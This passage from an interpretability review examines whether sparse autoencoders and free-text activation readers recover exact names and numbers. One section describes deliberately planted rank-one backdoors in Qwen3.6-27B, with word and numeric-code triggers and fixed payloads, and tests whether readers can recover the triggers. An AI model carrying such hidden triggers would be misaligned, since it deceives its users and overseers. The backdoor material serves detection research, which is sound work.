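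The model also uses position to find names. Before the name mover heads copy "Mary", the last token has received information about John and his position. The model can then find Mary by attending to the name that isn't John, without first bringing her name to the last token. The latents at that token might therefore represent John and the order of the names, even though the next word will be "Mary".

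An SAE could also give each full combination of attributes, such as "Mary receives, John gives, Mary comes first", its own latent. Makelov and colleagues estimate that this would take about 100,000 latents for their sentences, far more than their SAEs had. Exchanging one such latent would replace all three attributes at once. To detect such edits, the researchers measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

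Mary and John are common names, so the model has a familiar token for each and some associations, such as gender. An invented name would be a harder test. The model could use the same code for its role, because a name's position does not depend on what the name is. But the model would have to derive its identity from several tokens that rarely or never appeared together in training, and an SAE would be unlikely to have a latent for it. The active latents might include one for "unfamiliar name", like the one in Gemma 2, and others for the name's position, but none that distinguished it from another invented name. Repeating the edits with pairs of invented names would show whether the model still represents each with a single direction, and how many SAE latents it takes to replace one with the other.

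## What feature-based explanations lose about numbers and names

The active latents at an invented name may tell a reader what kind of thing it is but not which one. The same could happen with "Marie Curie" and "1867". The argument that it often does has three premises:

1. A reader of an SAE explanation has only its list of labels and strengths to go by.
2. The list identifies a number or a person only if no other number or person would produce the same latents, and if a reader can work this out from the labels.
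3. For many numbers and names, at least one of these conditions fails.

If all three are true, many explanations give the kind of thing and not the thing itself.

The first premise describes normal practice, but the strengths could contain more information than the labels. On a circle or a counting curve, for example, the strengths of two neighbouring latents locate a value between them. A reader can use this only if the labels make clear what a given strength means. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind Paulo and colleagues' labelling method, asked a language model to predict from the labels how strongly active latents had fired. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual strengths (0.16 to 0.21). For most latents, then, a reader who has the label learns little more from knowing that the strength was 6.2.

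The second premise can hold even if no label contains the name. "Radioactivity", "Nobel Prize winners" and "women in science" would make most readers think of Marie Curie. But the same labels fit her daughter Irène Joliot-Curie, who shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making new radioactive elements. Readers can use their own knowledge to make up for a missing label only if the active latents distinguish the two women.

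The third premise depends on evidence. The identity of a number or name can disappear at five points between the activation and the reader, and researchers have measured each with a different method.

### Items without a latent

SAEs tend to learn latents for common items and leave out rare ones, as happened with London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so nobody can count the missing ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. The rarest features could occur as seldom as once in 300,000 activations, and the most common about once in 16. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so it had room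 for every feature.

All four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct an activation fairly well from latents that don't match its underlying features. For a rare surname, it might use latents for surnames, Polish words and scientists, and the good reconstruction would hide the lack of a latent for the person.

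Recovery depended on the SAE's design as well as on how rare the features were. When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in BatchTopK, a similar design. These figures come from an artificial setup in which features occur independently, so they don't measure the share of names that a real SAE misses.

### Identity in the reconstruction error

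An SAE can also produce the same latents for two people whose activations differ. The small SAE with three directions in a plane gives the same strengths for (1, −0.2) as for (1, 0.2). Only the error differs, with a second coordinate of −0.2 for the first activation and 0.2 for the second. If one activation belongs to Marie Curie and the other to Lise Meitner, another physicist of her time, their explanations are identical. Later layers of the model can still distinguish the two women because those layers receive the original activations.

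In this example, the second coordinate of the error always equals the second coordinate of the activation, so a linear function of the activation predicts it perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the errors of real SAEs are partly predictable in the same way. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same passages badly, so adding latents may not help with a name that a small SAE reconstructs badly.

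These figures don't show how much of the error concerns identity, but the error clearly contains information the model uses. EleutherAI cites a test on GPT-4 in which replacing activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE worsened predictions as much as cutting the model's training compute by 90%. To test this directly for names, researchers could train one classifier to name the person from the error and another to name the person from the reconstruction.

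### General latents that stay silent

*A is for Absorption* studied feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. It used first letters as the test case because every word's first letter is known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for latents that detected the same letters as the probes.

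One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for the various spellings of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Setting the "short" latent to zero harmed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. Once the S component had been removed from its direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

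Absorption makes the code sparser. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent along the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions can replace two separate latents. The researchers reproduced this in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. An SAE can therefore fail this way even if every feature is a sparse, linear direction.

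To measure absorption, they counted words for which the probe was right, all the latents for the letter were inactive, and one other latent that partly matched the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe got right. The rate was above zero in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it rose with more latents and greater sparsity. It probably underestimates absorption because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Dalili and Mahdavi's scores on a related measure suggest that absorption also affects families such as weekdays and numbers.

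Absorption may cause a list of active latents to identify a famous person but omit the category they belong to. *A is for Absorption* cites work in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, split a latent for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A list that included the "Einstein" latent would identify him even if the latent for physicists did not activate.

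People are harder to identify when a reader has to combine general latents. Every pioneer of radioactivity is a scientist, so a latent for such pioneers could absorb "scientist", and the general "scientist" latent would then not activate for Marie Curie. If the pioneer latent were labeled only "radiation", a list with "radiation" and "Polish women" would fit a hospital patient as well as Curie. The reader couldn't rule out a scientist because "scientist" was missing from the list.

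### Latents that miss text like their own examples

A latent may also fail to fire for no obvious reason. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired, without a label for the latent, and had it write ten similar passages. They define the latent's sensitivity as the share of these new passages on which it fires.

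Researchers tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they measured, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Among these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages written for them, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Poor writing did not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples mixed in as a check.

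Most latents did well, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Rare names get latents only in large SAEs, where latents are less reliable on average. The sample probably included no latents for such names, because Tian and colleagues kept only latents for which they could find at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one in 130,000. This rule and another filter removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

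A latent can have high sensitivity but low recall for a number or a name. If it fires on 67 only when 67 is an age, the new passages used to measure sensitivity will also use 67 as an age, and the latent can score 100% while missing every other use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On French translations of the prompts, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A latent for "1867" or "Marie Curie" could have the same limitation, although the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet worked in several languages.

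### Labels broader than their latents

A specific latent may have a broad label. The clearest example in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a latent at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, whose Neuronpedia label mentioned coding syntax and web development. A passage about HTML written from this label did not activate the latent, but a passage written from a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Someone who saw the original label would learn that the text was about programming but not which language.

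He and colleagues tested many labels by having a language model write texts from them and checking whether the latents fired. In the two layers of Gemma 2 9B they tested, texts based on Neuronpedia's default labels activated the latent in 21% and 28% of cases. Labels written by GPT-5 raised this to 39% and 49%, and labels from a model they had trained for the task raised it to 46% and 55%. That training rewarded labels that make latents fire, so the measure favours their model. A label can also pass the test while describing only part of what a latent responds to. Tian and colleagues found that adding automatic labels to real examples made the new passages written from them less likely to activate a latent. They attribute this to labels that are too general.

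EleutherAI tested how well labels narrow down which latents are active on a token. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and a set of labels, and asked which latents were active on the last token. The model identified 42% of the active latents and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. The SAE had 131,000 latents, of which about 50 were active, so a 10% error rate means that about 13,000 inactive latents had labels that seemed to fit. Llama 3.1 70B identified only slightly more of the active latents (44%), which suggests that the smaller model's ability was not the main limit. Both results understate how useful an SAE is to a reader, because the reader already knows which latents are active and because the strongest latents were easier to predict.

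Some labels are completely wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a latent that identified examples about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If the latent activated on the name of an Italian town, a reader who trusted the label would think it had detected a person's name.

A few latents fire on different subjects in different texts, so no fixed label could be right for them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found a pair with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one latent fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. In pairs like this, the active latent often changed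 when the text moved to another topic or entity.

To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions and had a language model match the resulting text to one of the two latents by comparing it with examples. The match was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. These latents may mark which topic or person in a passage is the current one, without any content that would identify it elsewhere. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents encode a general property that is hard to describe.

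The losses caused by labels are the easiest of these to repair, because researchers can rewrite labels without retraining the SAE. But rewriting labels can't restore a difference that none of the active latents reflect.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

A defender of SAE explanations could still argue that dozens of latents are active on every token, and that together they might identify an item even if none does so alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* bears on this argument because it compares probes on up to 128 latents with probes on the whole activation. The comparison covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball, mostly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

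For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe was chosen in 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average AUC. SAE probes did not help when there were few training examples, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some training labels were wrong. Probes on raw activations also usually performed better after changes such as translating the prompts.

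All these probes read only the last token. Since a name or a year often covers several tokens, the researchers also tried using each latent's highest value over the whole text. On 60 of the tasks, this raised the share in which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the probes on raw activations could also combine tokens.

These results show that some usable information is missing from the latents or harder to read from them, even when the classifier can combine many of them. The classifier also had advantages over a human reader, because it used the latents' exact strengths, did not depend on their labels and learned from examples with known answers. Many of the tasks concern kinds, such as basketball players or politicians, which should suit SAEs better than individual people or years. Kantamneni and colleagues regard their study as one careful data point, not as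 a case against SAEs in general.

### SAEs with random directions

Researchers often use good scores on standard tests as evidence that latents match features of the model. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while keeping some of the SAE's parameters at or near random values. In the "frozen decoder" version, the latents' directions were random and never changed. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8. The table shows the main comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and, for reference, the level that requires no learning.

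| Measure | Trained SAE | Restricted SAE | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0 |
| How well labels predict firing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of probes on a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Changing one fact about an entity (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.50 |

The results close to those of trained SAEs come mostly from the soft-frozen version. Calling this version "random" is misleading, because its latents can still learn a good deal about a feature. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is any direction at right angles to it, the vector $0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$ satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{t}$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

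SAEs with fully frozen directions did worse on some tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL. But probes using a single latent from one of these SAEs reached 0.70, the same as probes on its trained counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a broad concept by chance.

A soft-frozen SAE can match the RAVEL scores that trained SAEs reached at the same layer in other studies, so such a score does not show that the latents correspond to the model's own features for a city's country or language. The probing tests covered broad concepts such as profession, sentiment and language, so they don't show whether a frozen SAE would contain a precise latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. If it did, finding one in a trained SAE would be much weaker evidence that the model has a feature for the bridge.

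### Discovering concepts instead of reading known ones

*Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be the weaker tool for probing and steering, where researchers choose a concept in advance, but defends them as a powerful tool for discovering unknown concepts. For example, they could reveal an unsuspected property that biases a model's decisions, or one that predicts patients' health.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues read those sentences and found that most were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. The latent led the researchers to the labeling errors, but they then found that a probe on raw activations could reveal them too.

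Identifying who a text mentions falls between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones. An analyst who suspects that the text mentions Marie Curie can train a probe for her, but an analyst with no idea whom the text is about would need a probe for every possible person. An SAE could help by suggesting candidates. For example, if a feature labelled "radioactivity" is active, Curie is worth testing for. The argument that SAEs are useful for discovery supports using their features to generate such guesses, but not accepting the guesses until another method has checked them.

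### Reading "Marie Curie was born in 1867"

Suppose an analyst who has never seen this sentence gets the explanations of two tokens from a middle layer. The model splits the year into "186" and "7". The latents in the table are hypothetical.

| Token | Label | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of "Marie Curie" | Radioactivity and its discoverers | 6.2 |
| | Women in science | 3.8 |
| | French surnames | 1.5 |
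| "7" | Dates in the nineteenth century | 5.4 |
| | Numbers ending in 7 | 2.9 |
| | Years of birth | 2.1 |

If the labels are accurate, they rule out Einstein and the year 1866. But every entry also fits "Irène Joliot-Curie was born in 1897", a true sentence about Marie Curie's daughter. From the labels alone, the year could be any of the ten years from 1807 to 1897 that end in 7.

Looking at another token might settle whether the person is Irène or her mother. If a latent at "186" had the label "the 1860s", the year would have to be 1867, and the analyst could exclude Irène by her age. This inference combines two token positions with knowledge of the tokenizer and a fact about the world. It would fail if the text contained a mistake. For example, if a sentence wrongly gave 1867 as Irène's year of birth, the analyst would name her mother.

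The table also doesn't show why it has no entry for Marie Curie. The SAE may have no latent for her, or one that fails to fire in this sentence. The difference between mother and daughter may be in the reconstruction error. Or the first latent may fire only on Marie Curie, in which case its label is too broad. The first latent could also have absorbed a general latent for scientists, which would explain why that one is missing. An analyst has to go back to the model to tell these cases apart.

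### Checks before naming a latent

Before claiming that a latent means "Marie Curie" or "1867", an analyst can do the following:

1. Test it on the closest alternatives. For Curie, these include Pierre Curie, Irène Joliot-Curie and the curie, a unit of radioactivity. For 1867, they include 1866, 1857, 1967 and 1,867 as a quantity.
2. Measure how often it fires when it should. The test texts should include other languages, her birth name Maria Skłodowska, descriptions that don't name her, and the year written in words. The analyst should also record the token on which the latent fires.
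3. Read weak activations as well as strong ones, then have a language model write new texts from the label. If the latent stays silent on them, the label is probably too broad or wrong.
4. Train a probe on raw activations to separate Marie from Irène, and train the same kind of probe on the latents and on the reconstruction error. If only the probe on the latents fails, the SAE has lost the difference.
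5. Search for an equally precise latent in an SAE with frozen random directions. Finding one would mean that the match in the trained SAE could be due to chance.
6. Remove the latent's direction from the activations at "Pierre Curie" and "Irène Joliot-Curie", as in the test with Paris and Lyon, to see whether it contains something they share with Marie.

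## Whether free-text readers of activations recover exact numbers and names

An SAE can describe an activation only with the latents in its dictionary. If this limit is why a list of labels fits both Marie Curie and her daughter, a free-text description of the same activation should distinguish them better. If the free-text description also leaves out the name, either the activation does not contain it or the two methods share a weakness. Researchers have recently built several free-text readers, which are language models that take an activation or a direction as input and output ordinary text.

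### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces an SAE's list of latents with a short text. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs a vector $R(z)$. Training lowers the average of

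$$\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a good reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. An untrained verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. After this step, an NLA typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training, 60 to 80%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. "Cycle-consistent" means that translating an activation into text and back should return the original activation.

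### Themes, names and details

To test how reliable the descriptions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that the text could confirm or refute and sorted them by specificity. Claims about themes (for example, that the text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty) were true more often than claims about named entities or about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not include.

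The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the test is a weak check on any single claim. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

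A small calculation shows why training may tolerate wrong names. Suppose each text mentions one of four equally common kings of the same dynasty. In every activation, the dynasty accounts for half of the squared length and the king for 2%, with the four kings' directions at right angles. If the verbalizer names the dynasty correctly but picks a king at random, the reconstructor does best to ignore the king's name and output the average of the four directions. The error from this part is then

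$$0.02 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.015$$

whichever king the description names. Naming the right king every time would remove this 0.015, while leaving out the dynasty could cost up to 0.5. Training therefore rewards the right theme much more than the right name, and a wrong name costs no more than giving none. A wrong king can even help if the description doesn't mention the dynasty, because his name still identifies it. This would explain why deleting related false claims did more harm than deleting unrelated ones.

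Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE latents generally supported the descriptions, but the two were hard to compare because the descriptions were often more specific than the broad concepts that latents capture. Specific claims were also the ones most often false, though some exact details were right. In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions pointed to the full answer, 491, while the SAE latents indicated only that it ended in 91.

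### Writing text that excites a direction

It is hard to check a description against the activation it describes. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, avoid this problem by training a model to write examples. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction $\mathbf{v}$ from the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B and writes a text $x$. Its reward is

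$$s(\mathbf{v}, x) = \max_t\ \cos\big(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{h}_t(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at layer 42 for token $t$ of the text. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model. The training directions were activations from English web text and directions from an SAE.

Both MAEM and an NLA recover themes well. De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed a direction for each of 334 concepts by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Given eight texts from one of the readers, a judge model picked the right concept out of ten 96% of the time for MAEM and 93% for the NLA.

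Specific things were harder to recover. In another test, Qwen read 92 questions that each depend on something unnamed, and the readers received the activation at the last token. The NLA named the missing thing in at least one of eight descriptions for 81.5% of the questions, and MAEM did so for 50%. The NLA's descriptions were about four times as long as MAEM's, but the NLA still named the missing thing for 67% of the questions when the researchers cut its descriptions to 64 tokens.

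On a question about the capital of the largest island nation, MAEM wrote a quiz question about Indonesia, the right country, in seven of eight texts, while the NLA's descriptions suggested Australia or New Zealand. On a question about the country most famous for Carnival, the NLA correctly named Brazil every time, while MAEM wrote about Jamaica in seven of eight texts. The wrong answers kept the form of the question and the kind of country but named the wrong country.

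The score that MAEM learns from did not favour the right name in the Indonesian case. The cosine similarity for MAEM's texts was highest, at 0.36 to 0.42, on the question's last word, "at", and close to zero on "Indonesia". The NLA's texts, which suggested the wrong countries, reached 0.24 to 0.45.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also gave MAEM the directions of about 2,000 latents from an SAE at layer 42. They counted a latent as a failure when none of eight texts activated it.

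| What the latent responds to | Latents | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | 191 | 1.6% |
| A word | 818 | 4.5% |
| An entity | 120 | 14.2% |
| A number | 55 | 27.3% |

Digits alone do not explain the failures, because latents that fired most strongly on a digit, a punctuation mark or a space were no harder than the rest. Suitable text also exists for most of the entity latents. Among the entity latents in a smaller set, MAEM failed on 9.9%, while a language model given 16 passages on which each latent fired, but not the latent's direction, failed on only 1.2%.

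### Codes that trigger an adapter but cannot be read

To test MAEM on exact numbers and words, De Schamphelaere and colleagues installed 48 separate backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B. Each had a trigger that made the model continue with a fixed list of words, the payload. In 32 backdoors, the trigger was an ordinary word. For instance, "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy". The other 16 used a three-digit code, as in a sentence ending in "your SEP code 864", which led to "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom".

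Each backdoor is a rank-one adapter, a small addition to a single weight matrix. Here the matrix is the up-projection in the MLP of layer 42, and the adapter changes the MLP's output by

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\ \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{x}) \odot \mathbf{b}\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input at one token, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The read vector $\mathbf{a}$ sets how strongly the adapter acts on this input, and the write vector $\mathbf{b}$ sets what it adds. The factor $\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{x})$ is the MLP's own gate, which lets some neurons through and blocks others.

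The numeric adapters were selective, producing the payload on 95.3% of new prompts with their own code, 4.5% of prompts with a code that differed in one digit, and 0.1% of prompts with another adapter's code. One would therefore expect the read vector to identify the code. The researchers gave MAEM each vector and counted how many of its 16 texts contained the trigger or a word of the payload. For comparison, they searched 10 million 32-token passages of web text for the 16 with the highest cosine similarity to the same direction. Of the thematic adapters, the search figures cover only the first 16.

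| Direction and target | MAEM | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| Read vector, thematic trigger | 69% | 49% |
| Read vector, three-digit code | 0% | 5% |
| Write vector, payload of a thematic adapter | 85% | 2% |
| Write vector, payload of a numeric adapter | 21% | 2% |

The 69% is an upper limit because De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both signs of the read vector and kept the one whose texts named the trigger more often. Reversing the sign of both vectors leaves the adapter unchanged, so researchers cannot tell which sign to use. An analyst who did not know the trigger would have to read the texts from both signs, and only 35% of those name it.

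For the codes, the result was 0% with either sign. About a quarter of the texts contained some number, and their subjects were numerical, such as equations, sums and running totals. MAEM recovered that the trigger was a number, but not which number.

One possible explanation is that a read vector can separate 864 from other codes even if some other text activates it more strongly. In an invented example, suppose the vector's dot product with the input is 5 for a prompt ending in 864, 1 for the same prompt with another code, and 6 for a passage of running totals. The adapter would pass every test against other codes, but a search for the text that activates the vector most would find the running totals. Running the adapters on MAEM's own texts would test this explanation. If it is right, the payload should appear after some of them.

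The corpus search supports this explanation. The corpus's 320 million tokens of web text almost certainly contain most of the codes many times, yet only 5% of the top passages had the right one. MAEM's search was also imperfect, since its best texts for the numeric read vectors averaged a cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the best corpus passages.

The read vector may also contain only part of what makes an adapter selective, because the gate also depends on the input and could respond differently to different codes. For the numeric adapters, 12% of MAEM's texts from the read vector named the payload, which suggests that this vector partly encodes what the adapter writes. Tokenization may add to the difficulty. If Qwen3.6 uses one token per digit, like other Qwen models, the adapter has to detect 864 at the "4", using information about the "8" and the "6" that earlier layers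 have moved to that position. MAEM's text would have to recreate that combination.

### Activation oracles and arithmetic

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a system prompt, classifying texts, and predicting the tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received.

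An oracle can sometimes recover an exact word. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The prompts did not mention the word, and the oracle had been trained only with the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the secrets in advance. It named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

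Activation oracles did much worse on numbers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on arithmetic problems. The oracle had to predict the model's answer from activations taken before the model had written any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.

The paper also describes two ways an oracle can appear to read an activation when it does not. It may reconstruct the nearby text and paraphrase it, which the paper calls text inversion. Because the oracle is itself a capable language model, it may also answer from knowledge in its own weights. This second problem was clearest on topics that Chinese models censor, where the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers.

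Asking a question can also prompt an invented answer. An oracle that cannot read the result of a sum will still produce a number when asked for one, whereas an NLA's description need not mention a number. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat unprompted descriptions as stronger evidence.

### Why the details go missing

The activation at the token and layer that researchers choose may not contain some details. GPT-J, for instance, starts to compute the sum of two numbers only about halfway through its layers. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their oracles on activations from that depth, which in some models may be too early to contain the answer to an arithmetic problem.

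The output of NLAs also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents describing an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms for these flaws and sometimes named the study. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not produce these terms, though it often mentioned individual biases that the study listed.

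Some of these failures occur even though the activations contain the number. Probes built from sine waves read number tokens from the middle layers of several models with high accuracy. The numeric adapters are even clearer evidence, because they could respond to their own codes only if the input to layer 42's MLP differed from one code to another. The SAE's fixed dictionary is not the only cause of the loss, because readers without a dictionary also fail to recover numbers when the activations contain them.

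A more likely reason for many of these failures is that the exact name or number adds little to the training score. NLAs, MAEM and SAEs all learn to match an activation as a whole, and capturing the theme improves that match much more than capturing the detail that separates 1867 from 1866. The deletion test and the similar scores for texts with the right and wrong countries both fit this account, but neither isolates the effect of the training objective. Researchers could isolate it by training two readers on the same activations and giving only one an extra reward for distinguishing similar numbers.

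More training on the difficult cases may not be enough. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained MAEM further on passages that activate the latents it had missed, its failure rate rose from 11.6% to 25.5%. They suggest that a single direction may not determine the context in which a latent fires. If so, other readers should fail on the same latents.

The reader's own knowledge helps explain what it substitutes for a missing detail, such as Jamaica for Brazil. That knowledge can also supply a correct answer that the activation didn't contain. A verbalizer that recovers the question about Carnival could work out "Brazil" by itself, so the NLA's 81.5% may overstate how often the activation contained the missing thing. Similarly, the NLA that named the Oxford study started as a copy of the model that had learned about it, so the name may have come from the NLA's own knowledge.

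Researchers can check for such guesses by running the reader without an activation or with one from another example. In the backdoor experiment's version of this check, MAEM's texts for one adapter named another adapter's target at most 2% of the time, so its success with payloads came from the directions.

Another experiment could edit an NLA's text to test whether it can convey an exact year. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation while the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Using the same method to change "1867" to "1866", or Marie Curie to Irène Joliot-Curie, would show whether the two reconstructions differ and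 whether adding their difference changes the model's output. If the reconstructions were the same, training would not reward the verbalizer for writing the right year rather than the wrong one.
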